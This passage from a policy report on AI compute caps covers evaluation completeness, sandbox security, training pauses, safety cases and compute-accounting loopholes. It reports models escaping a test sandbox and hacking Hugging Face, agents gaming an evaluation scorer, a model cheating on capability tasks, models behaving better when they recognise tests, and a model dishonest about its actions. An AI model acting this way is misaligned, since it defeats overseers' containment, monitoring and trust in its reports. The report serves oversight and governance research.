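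Halving the fleet had roughly halved the number of people exposed to its flaws, but each remaining vehicle was as likely as before to make the same mistake. The operation ended because of a single crash and doubts about the company's honesty, not because of a measured failure rate. A regulator that relied only on the 3/*n* calculation would have needed far more miles to reach a decision.

### Limited releases of frontier models

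AI companies have already voluntarily restricted some releases. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same for the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. These restrictions don't necessarily limit how much each approved user can use a capability, so a few dozen approved organisations could together run more agents than a million ordinary users.

Toh and Jain would turn this practice into a three-tier system run by regulators. Anyone could download weak models for learning, users of stronger models would increasingly have to identify themselves, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through services that log their activity. A model would get the widest access its tier allows only after it had passed the relevant evaluations and its safeguards had withstood attempts to remove them. Good results would not move a highly capable model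 into a more open tier.

Evidence from vetted users underrepresents deliberate misuse. A bank that uses a model to find holes in its own software can reveal how often the model breaks something by accident, but the bank has no reason to attack anyone else. Its clean record is therefore almost no evidence about misuse by the general public. Before widening access, a developer would need to have testers act as the attackers it had kept out and give them enough time and freedom to try new methods.

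A limited release is a cap tied to safety evaluations only if the developer or a regulator states in advance which evaluation must be finished before the next group gets access. Otherwise, the developer could widen access because a rival had released a similar model or more chips had arrived.

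## Deciding when a safety evaluation is complete

Testers can always try another prompt, build a better tool or fine-tune the model for one more week, so a safety evaluation has no natural end. A regulator who promises to raise a cap once evaluations end must define when testers may stop. Otherwise the developer will decide, and it has an incentive to stop early because every extra week of testing may delay its next training run or release.

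### A completion checklist

A regulator could call an evaluation complete when the developer has filed a truthful record of six items.

| Item | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Risks covered | A result for every danger on the regulator's list, and the developer's account of dangers missing from the list |
| Effort | The attempts, tools, fine-tuning, staff time and compute that testers used to draw out the model's full ability |
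| Safeguards | The results of attacks on the monitoring, containment and refusal training that the developer plans to rely on |
| Outside evaluators | Who they were, how long they had, what they could examine, and any request the developer refused |
| Unresolved findings | Every worrying result that testers have not explained or fixed |
| Signature | A named person who had the power to refuse, and the reasons of anyone who disagreed |

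An evaluation record can be complete and still contain unfavourable results. Most entries are facts that an inspector can check, such as whether testers made 20 attempts or 200. Unresolved findings are harder because someone has to judge whether a strange result is noise or a sign of danger. The safest rule would keep the evaluation open until testers had explained the result or shown that a fix worked, but this would bring back some of the judgement that a completion-only rule was meant to avoid.

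The record also has to identify the exact version of the model tested. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies' policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment, and after deployment. If a developer keeps training a model after the tests, the results describe an earlier version.

At present, the people who sign off on safety evaluations mostly work for the developer. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI that evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. An insider could reasonably sign a statement that the tests took place, especially if a false statement carried a penalty. But if the release condition is that the model has passed, someone who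 doesn't profit from the next training run should sign.

### How a completion-only rule rewards shallow testing

Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. If testers try it ten times, the chance that they see at least one success is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

Evaluators who make 200 attempts to get harmful help from a model have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, while those who make only 10 will probably find nothing. If a rule specifies the test but not the number of attempts, both evaluations count as complete, and the developer can choose the smaller one at a twentieth of the cost. An attacker can keep trying well past the tenth attempt.

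Testing lightly saves the developer time and avoids giving a regulator grounds to block the release. Requiring the model to pass the evaluation would strengthen the second motive, because a dangerous result would then stop the company from growing. Whether a rule requires a pass or only a completed evaluation, it needs to set a minimum level of testing effort.

Counting attempts to find dangerous abilities helps, but a developer could make 200 careless ones. A regulator could check the testers by giving them a model with a hidden ability that the regulator knows about. If the testers missed it with their usual methods and budget, their finding nothing in a real model would be weak evidence that it has no dangerous abilities.

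### Results that leave the question open

Thorough testing may still not settle how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Sol cheated on some tasks, and the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored the cheating.

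The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one. If a regulator had promised to raise a cap only for models with a time horizon below 40 hours, whether the cap was raised would have depended on the scoring rule. Choosing the rule in advance would prevent an argument afterwards but would not reveal how capable the model was. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly, or it may be able to but have found an easier way to score.

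A model that behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested will look safer than it is. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. OpenAI studied the run with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models work covertly against their developers.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of realistic situations but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 20.6% of tests at random, testers will measure a rate of about 4%, close to the true rate. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.25%. The rise to 20.6% is therefore worrying mainly as a trend, unless the model is best at recognising the tests that matter most.

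Testers who rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it recognises a test will miss whatever the model leaves out. Pachocki acknowledged in September that the reasoning of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI has suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds above which a model would be blocked, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. A regulator could likewise refuse to count a behavioural test as complete if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit.

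The regulator needs a default for other unclear results. It could base the next step on the least favourable reading. A developer whose model might have a time horizon of either 11 or 270 hours would then get the step suited to a 270-hour model until testers had narrowed the range. This would give the developer a reason to pay for better measurement.

### The Hugging Face incident

An evaluation can also cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a combination of its models in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. The models ran without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay inside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The models used a software vulnerability to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share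 AI models. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. They seemed to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

OpenAI had a reason to remove the guardrails, since testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. To see its full ability, they have to give it tools, time and freedom to act, which are also the conditions under which it can do the most damage. If a cap requires evaluations at every step, developers will have to create those conditions for each new and more capable model.

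A sandbox that contained one generation of models may not contain the next. OpenAI reported in July that its earlier models used to stop when they reached the limits of their environment, but a new model built to work for long periods often kept looking for ways around them. Mediafax notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also escaped from controlled test environments during the summer.

A developer should therefore have to show that its test environment is secure before it starts a dangerous evaluation. OpenAI now trains and tests its frontier models without live internet access, which it calls "building an offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This is safer, but it may make the evaluations less informative, because testers can't observe how a model treats real outsiders and the model may more easily recognise an artificial world as a test.

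### The holds of August and September

OpenAI's holds in 2026 are an example of a developer deciding for itself that testing is complete. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time and restarted those that met new security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) says this work caused great cost and delay to frontier research but does not give a figure.

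In the same post, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models meant for release. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It named no test result that would have prolonged the pause, so the pause was more like a waiting period with planned work than a cap that lifts only when a safety condition is met.

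Part of the cost will continue because the monitoring uses compute. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% as much as the model activity it covers. If the system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run, which is the closest any of these holds came to a cap. It first wanted to learn from smaller runs and evaluations how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether there was more evidence of alignment. The run was still on hold when OpenAI published the post. OpenAI did not say in the post how much evidence would be enough, so an outsider could not use the post to check whether a restart came too early.

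The next incident came on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had also replayed the records of the July incident through the system. In that replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September alert is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay, because OpenAI already knew about the July attack when it expanded the system.

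OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. To decide when to resume, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still provided limited internet access, Business Standard reports. Some let agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

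OpenAI repaired the flaws and ended its September pause on 1 October, after 11 days, resuming RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about 8.5% in 11 days, so by that measure OpenAI lost little progress. It also used a vast amount of computing power to search for vulnerabilities.

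Part of OpenAI's evidence for resuming was that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the agents tried, as with the dangerous task that succeeds in 2% of attempts, and on how capable they were. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuing attacks by teams of the company's strongest models, but those models may miss a weakness that the next one will find.

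On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. Under the checklist, these findings would remain unresolved until somebody retested the systems.

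A hold also requires a way to stop models quickly. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to write its own off switch.

### A cancelled release and Anthropic's pause

Separately from the training pause, OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

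OpenAI set no condition for releasing that version later. It hopes to do more RL on the same base model and use the results in future models, so it has not lost all the work that went into GPT-6.1. thezvi thinks the cancellation left Anthropic with a clear lead among the most capable models, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

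This evaluation gave OpenAI a usable answer because it compared the new model with one already on the market. A regulator could likewise require each model to be at least as honest and controllable as the last approved one, which would avoid the argument over an absolute pass mark. But a more capable model can do more damage at the same rate of misbehaviour, so the permitted rate would have to fall as capability rose.

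Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, it disclosed on 31 August. If a cap had depended on those cyber evaluations, the halt would have kept the cap in place for longer. That seems the right default, since it gives the developer a strong reason to make testing safe again. Letting the cap rise because testing is too dangerous would exempt the models that most need testing.

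OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. No outside body could prolong any of these pauses, and the companies did not have to publish the evidence before they resumed.

### A list of tests or a safety case

A fixed list of tests is the simplest way to define completion. Developers know what to prepare for, and a regulator can compare companies and generations of models. However, a list covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written. A list drawn up in June 2026 might well have included hacking, and OpenAI could have completed it using the kind of evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

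A safety case is broader because it covers the model, its safeguards and its setting together. It holds only for that setting, so a case for a customer chatbot would not justify letting the same model help develop its successor. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, while Buhl and colleagues also apply them to development, including training and fine-tuning.

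The drawback of a safety case is that the developer writes it and chooses which evidence to emphasise. A regulator can quickly see whether a developer has filed one, but needs expertise to find the weak step in its argument. If the rule required only that a safety case exist, a company could comply by filing a bad one. It is probably best to require both the list, as a minimum for every developer, and a safety case that explains why the results are good enough and what the list leaves out.

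On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI endorsed requiring safety cases before training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

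*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the procedure. The team responsible for a training run writes the case, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk. The first team must reply. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

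OpenAI published these practices while it was still putting them into effect. Under them, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. A regulator could copy this rule, so that an evaluation counts as complete only while the facts it relies on remain true.

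thezvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice, but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One complaint is that it does not count an attempted breach as an incident if something prevents the attempt or the model gives up for strategic reasons. The writer would also extend the veto to the board and technical staff, since the three named roles all belong to one level of management.

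The guidelines cover only RL training, as The Indian Express points out, but OpenAI has gradually added checks at other stages. The risk assessment in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internal deployment only in some cases. By September, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use of Astra, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). On 18 November, OpenAI announced that a model must have a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

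These reviews are close to the release conditions a cap needs, but the company still decides what counts as good enough. It says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared limits similar to Pachocki's, but they do not specify how a developer would pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

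A written dissent is useful only if its author feels free to write it. Around the time training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. OpenAI accuses them of sharing sensitive information, some of it with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They say they acted within their roles, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Mediafax reports that a research manager at OpenAI denied that the company fires people for raising concerns.

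The public evidence does not show who is right, but the dispute matters for the design of a cap because staff who find a flaw in a safety case need to know exactly what they may tell an outside evaluator. A regulator could protect them by creating a secure channel for such reports and banning retaliation against anyone who uses it.

### Evaluators' time and access

Outside evaluators are scarce, and a useful evaluation takes a lot of their time. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of assessments inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people there for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors would detect it.

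That comes to 24 person-months for one set of questions at one company. If five companies each needed a similar assessment twice a year, the work would occupy 20 full-time specialists. Assessing risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research would require more people with different skills.

A four-month assessment is also long compared with the time between steps. At 15-fold annual growth, a developer reaches the end of a fourfold step in about 6.1 months. If it then waited four months for evaluators and made no progress in the meantime, its effective compute would grow about fivefold a year, compared with ninefold under a six-week hold. Fivefold growth may be a reasonable pace, but a shortage of evaluators would be a poor reason to adopt it.

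Evaluators can shorten the wait by starting before a model is finished. OpenAI, for example, will give Apollo access to training data, monitoring records and intermediate versions of models. If outside teams did most of their work during a training run, they would need only a shorter set of checks at the end. But they would have to be inside the companies almost continuously, and might become reluctant to annoy the companies.

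METR has shown that outsiders can assess several companies within a short period. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with a one-month assessment window at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR was studying the risks from misaligned agents inside the companies, so a cap that also covered misuse by customers would need further work.

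An evaluator's findings can be weaker when the company being evaluated sets the terms of access. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, objected that OpenAI could redact material and might withdraw future access if it disliked the conclusions. OpenAI's new terms for Apollo address part of this objection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

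OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi argues that they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. That access would matter under a cap because an evaluator who sees only selected models and records cannot confirm that the developer has tested everything it should.

Someone also has to fund and train more evaluators. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation relies on a private assessment industry that barely exists yet. Commenting on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. A government team could also keep its access after publishing an unfavourable report, whereas a private firm might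 lose its next contract unless the law let the regulator choose the assessor and made the developer pay.

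## Counting what is capped, and how the count can be gamed

A cap restrains a developer only if someone can count what the developer has used. For training compute, the count begins with a simple formula, but much of recent models' ability comes from work that the formula leaves out. A developer can therefore stay within the limit as counted and still build a much stronger model than the cap was meant to allow.

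### Counting a training run

Suppose that a model uses 2 × 10^11 weights for each token and that its developer trains it on 2 × 10^13 tokens. (Many large models use only some of their weights at a time, and only these active weights enter the count.) At six operations per active weight for each token, the run takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, along with one based on the hardware:

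compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average share of peak speed achieved.

An inspector can use the second formula to check the first. If the developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed, the declared run should take about 69 days. If the chips were busy for 140 days, the developer either trained a larger model than it declared, used the chips inefficiently, or also ran something else on them.

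The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. That is good enough for a reporting threshold, but it could distort a cap. If a developer reports 10^26 FLOP for its last model and 4 × 10^26 for the next, the true figures could be 0.7 × 10^26 and 5.2 × 10^26 without exceeding the permitted error. The real step would then be 7.4-fold, larger than the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy. A regulator could shrink the error by making developers use the same method for both estimates and correct them from chip records after the run.

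### What the formula leaves out

The example so far covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Suppose the developer then uses reinforcement learning, with the model attempting 10 million tasks 64 times each and writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. Each token takes about eight operations per active weight, two to produce it and six to train on it, so this stage adds about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A count based only on the pretraining data would miss nearly half of the total compute.

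The EU has had to decide what to include in the count because its AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models, and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and that the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. These rules don't limit how large a model may be, but a cap would need similar accounting rules.

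| Use of compute | EU treatment | Effect if a cap used the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other changes to the weights | Included | The count covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining |
| Synthetic data (made by a model) that stays private | Included, even for discarded samples | Stockpiled data uses up part of the next allowance |
| Synthetic data that anyone can obtain | Excluded | A developer can escape the count by publishing data, but its rivals can use the data too |
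| Merged or inherited weights | Their earlier training included | A developer cannot reset the count by starting a new run from an old model |
| A larger model that teaches a smaller one | The teacher's training excluded | The smaller model looks cheaper than it was |
| Separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning | Excluded | The count leaves out part of the cost |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | Excluded | Testing does not use up the allowance |
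| Experiments that only teach researchers better methods | Excluded | Methods can improve without limit |
| Inference after release | No rule | A model can reason for longer without using any allowance |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive reading of the law. The Commission also expects to change the list of exclusions as technology develops. A cap would need the same flexibility, but developers planning a run that takes months would want the rules to stay the same until it ends.

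### How inspectors can check the figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information and test models, but it has no independent meter that would reveal a false compute figure.

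The readiness ratings below for records, workload classifiers, power monitoring and on-chip meters follow Ansari.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and cloud records | Number of chips, hours of use, power and network traffic | Available now | Nobody combines the records of different companies |
| Embedded auditors | What each large job was for | Early agreements and pilots | Mixed uses are hard to classify |
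| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Depends on legal protection | Someone has to know and be willing to speak |
| Workload classifiers | Whether chips are training a model | Available if the cloud company cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested them against disguised training |
| Power monitoring | Large data centres and long, heavy use | Available for rough checks | Scientific computing can look similar |
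| On-chip meters | Operations that each chip performed | Years away | No working prototype |
| Independent capability tests | A model much stronger than its declared compute would suggest | In use, mostly by agreement with developers | The developer may supply the wrong version |

Auditors could start by comparing a company's total supply of compute with its declared uses. A company with 100,000 chips like those in the example can perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If auditors cannot account for a quarter of that, the company could have hidden another run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Auditors can do this check without understanding every experiment, and the company's electricity bills provide a second estimate.

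Software can help auditors decide which jobs to examine. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so auditors would still have to check each flagged job themselves.

Meters inside the chips would be harder to game. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its low-level software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A cap introduced in the next few years would therefore depend mainly on records and people.

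For a domestic cap, Lifland and colleagues think staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh, but they would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. Hundreds of people may know about a large training run, so hiding one is risky for a company, though much less so for a government that can silence its researchers. Ansari argues that inspectors should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because nobody can make equipment tamper-proof.

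Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. Below that size, data centres start to look like ordinary buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

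A high cap is therefore much easier to police than a low one. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need more than three years to exceed a cap of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but only three days to exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, searching for hidden data centres is the first part of an agreement to fail. Tracking new chips stays feasible for longer because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their key components.

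### Nvidia's chips for China

A developer can comply with a cap and still defeat its purpose, as Nvidia did with American export limits. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that both had high processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 limited to the same rate.

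Nvidia sold these chips openly and legally. In October 2023, the government closed the gap by removing the condition about data exchange, so that the rule covered chips based on their processing power alone. It also set a second limit, on processing power per unit of chip area, so that a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by selling the same power as several smaller chips.

The new rule did not recall the chips Nvidia had already delivered. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The main run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. It had far less processing power, but its fast memory suited it to inference. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant licences.

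Signs that developers are gaming an AI cap would include a cluster of training runs just below the limit or a sudden change in something the rule does not count. A regulator could reduce the problem by applying the cap to any model that exceeds at least one of several limits, instead of only to models that exceed all of them. It would also need to be able to change the rule within weeks. The American government took a year to revise its chip export rules, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile chips.

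### Splitting and reusing training runs

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to obtain a more capable model without crossing a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use one model to teach another, enlarge a trained model, or use more compute at inference.

Developers can use fine-tuning to split one training run into two. Under a cap of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 3 × 10^26, save the weights, and call the next 3 × 10^26 a separate project. Pistillo and Villalobos found that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, left room for this because it required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The EU's guidelines do count it, and treat everything a company develops from one large pretraining run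 as the same model.

An inspector can recognise a training run that continues from an earlier model by its first measurements. A network with random weights gives roughly equal probability to every possible next token. With 100,000 possible tokens, its average error starts at about ln(100,000), or 11.5. A run that starts near 2 is using weights that were already trained, and the regulator should add the compute used to train them to the total.

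Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or several. They take a 2% fall in a model's average error as the smallest clear improvement. In the scaling data they use, the error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so a 2% fall requires

0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. The exemption would spare the thousands of people who make small changes to public models. But a small average improvement can conceal a large one on a particular task, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a case in which 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved performance. A cap on a few large developers could simply count all their fine-tuning.

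Counting inherited compute doesn't fully solve the problem of enlarged models. A developer can add untrained weights to a trained model and reach a given performance with 20% to 76% less compute than it would need to train a model of that size from scratch. At a 76% saving, 4 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model equivalent to one that took 1.7 × 10^27, one fourfold step higher. The inspector would see the number of weights jump between saved versions. A regulator could then lower the developer's limit by the estimated saving, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest.

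### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given ability by up to about tenfold. The reduction varies a lot. In one set of experiments they describe, the best distilled models matched the others with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

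A teacher that nobody outside the company knows about is more worrying. If a cap covered only released models, a developer could train an enormous teacher, keep it private, and sell a student that fits under the cap. The teacher would have to produce huge amounts of text that went to no customer, and the company's inference records would show this. Testers might also notice that the student scored far better than other models with the same declared compute.

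The EU's rules are not entirely clear on how to count distillation. The Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total, but it also lists distillation as a step that can be part of a single model's development. In one law firm's reading, smaller versions still count as general-purpose models if the originals did (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A cap would have to settle how distillation counts, because the answer might decide whether a developer had broken the law.

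Adding all of the teacher's training compute to every student's count would be too harsh, since a small model for phones could then count as a frontier model. A better rule would apply the cap to every model a company trains, including those it never releases. If the teacher is within the cap and evaluators have examined it, the student needs only a shorter check. If the teacher came from elsewhere and nobody has examined it, the regulator could lower the student's limit tenfold, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest.

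### Buying capability with inference

A developer that has reached its training limit can still get better results by using more inference compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute on each request can replace about 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

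They would add this saving to a model's training total. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer raises that to 10^14, the regulator would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. (Their example uses 10^15, but the thousandfold increase they describe would give 10^14.) They warn that the exchange rate differs between tasks, so a single conversion would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

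They also doubt that many companies would use this loophole, because every answer would cost much more. That cost is a good reason to expect little use of it in a free chatbot, but it is less reassuring for cyberattacks or AI research, where one excellent answer may be worth thousands of times the price of an ordinary one. Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if reasoning replaces larger pretraining runs as the main source of progress, more companies could reach the frontier and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few giant runs.

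The sign to look for is a test score that keeps climbing as the model gets more time, together with long internal jobs in the company's records. Evaluators should test a model with the most inference that any customer or employee may use on one task. The regulator could then make that amount the limit until the next evaluation. Ansari finds that no control on inference is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A domestic regulator with access to company records could enforce this limit, but an international body would find it much harder.

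### Preparing during a hold

During a hold on training, a developer can use its idle chips to generate data for the next run. Suppose it runs the model with 2 × 10^11 active weights on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^14 useful operations per second. In a six-week hold, the developer could produce about 9 × 10^13 tokens, 4.5 times the original training set. Much of this might be useless, but the developer could keep only the best tenth.

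The company's records would show heavy inference without matching customer use, and its stored data would grow. The EU's accounting rule handles this well if the data stay private. Under that rule, the roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP needed to produce the stockpile would count towards the next model's compute, even if the developer discarded nine-tenths of the text. A stricter regulator could forbid the use of any data generated during a hold. Either rule would require companies to record when and how they made each dataset, and auditors to compare those records with the files used in training.

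Because a hold would probably allow safety research, a developer could also label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project's main answer is compulsory publication, which removes most of the advantage of doing so. Lifland and colleagues also suggest that auditors could instead confirm the purpose of the work and estimate how much it would improve the company's main models. The regulator would then adjust the compute set aside for safety according to how much of the benefit from that compute went into capabilities.

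Auditors could look for code or data that moves from a safety project into the next training run. This wouldn't prove cheating, since a better way to catch a model's mistakes may improve both safety and capability. A sensible rule might let the company use the result but count the compute behind it against the capability allowance. The same rule should apply to evaluations. The EU excludes their compute from its count only if they do nothing to improve the model, so a developer that trains on its test results should lose the exemption.

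### Partners and other countries

A developer could also have another company generate training data or run reinforcement learning tasks on its own chips, then sell back the graded results. Lifland and colleagues would forbid capped companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Payments, large transfers of data and shared staff could reveal such an arrangement. A regulator could count any work done "on behalf of" a developer, a phrase the EU already uses to define a model's development.

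Compute added by independent partners is harder to count. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. A partner could therefore add up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the first example without taking on those duties. If five companies each did this in turn, and each treated the model it received as the original, total compute would grow 4.2-fold. The one-third rule reasonably spares small businesses paperwork, but a cap that used it could miss growth as large as a fourfold step. The cap should count all the compute used to train a model, including what later companies add.

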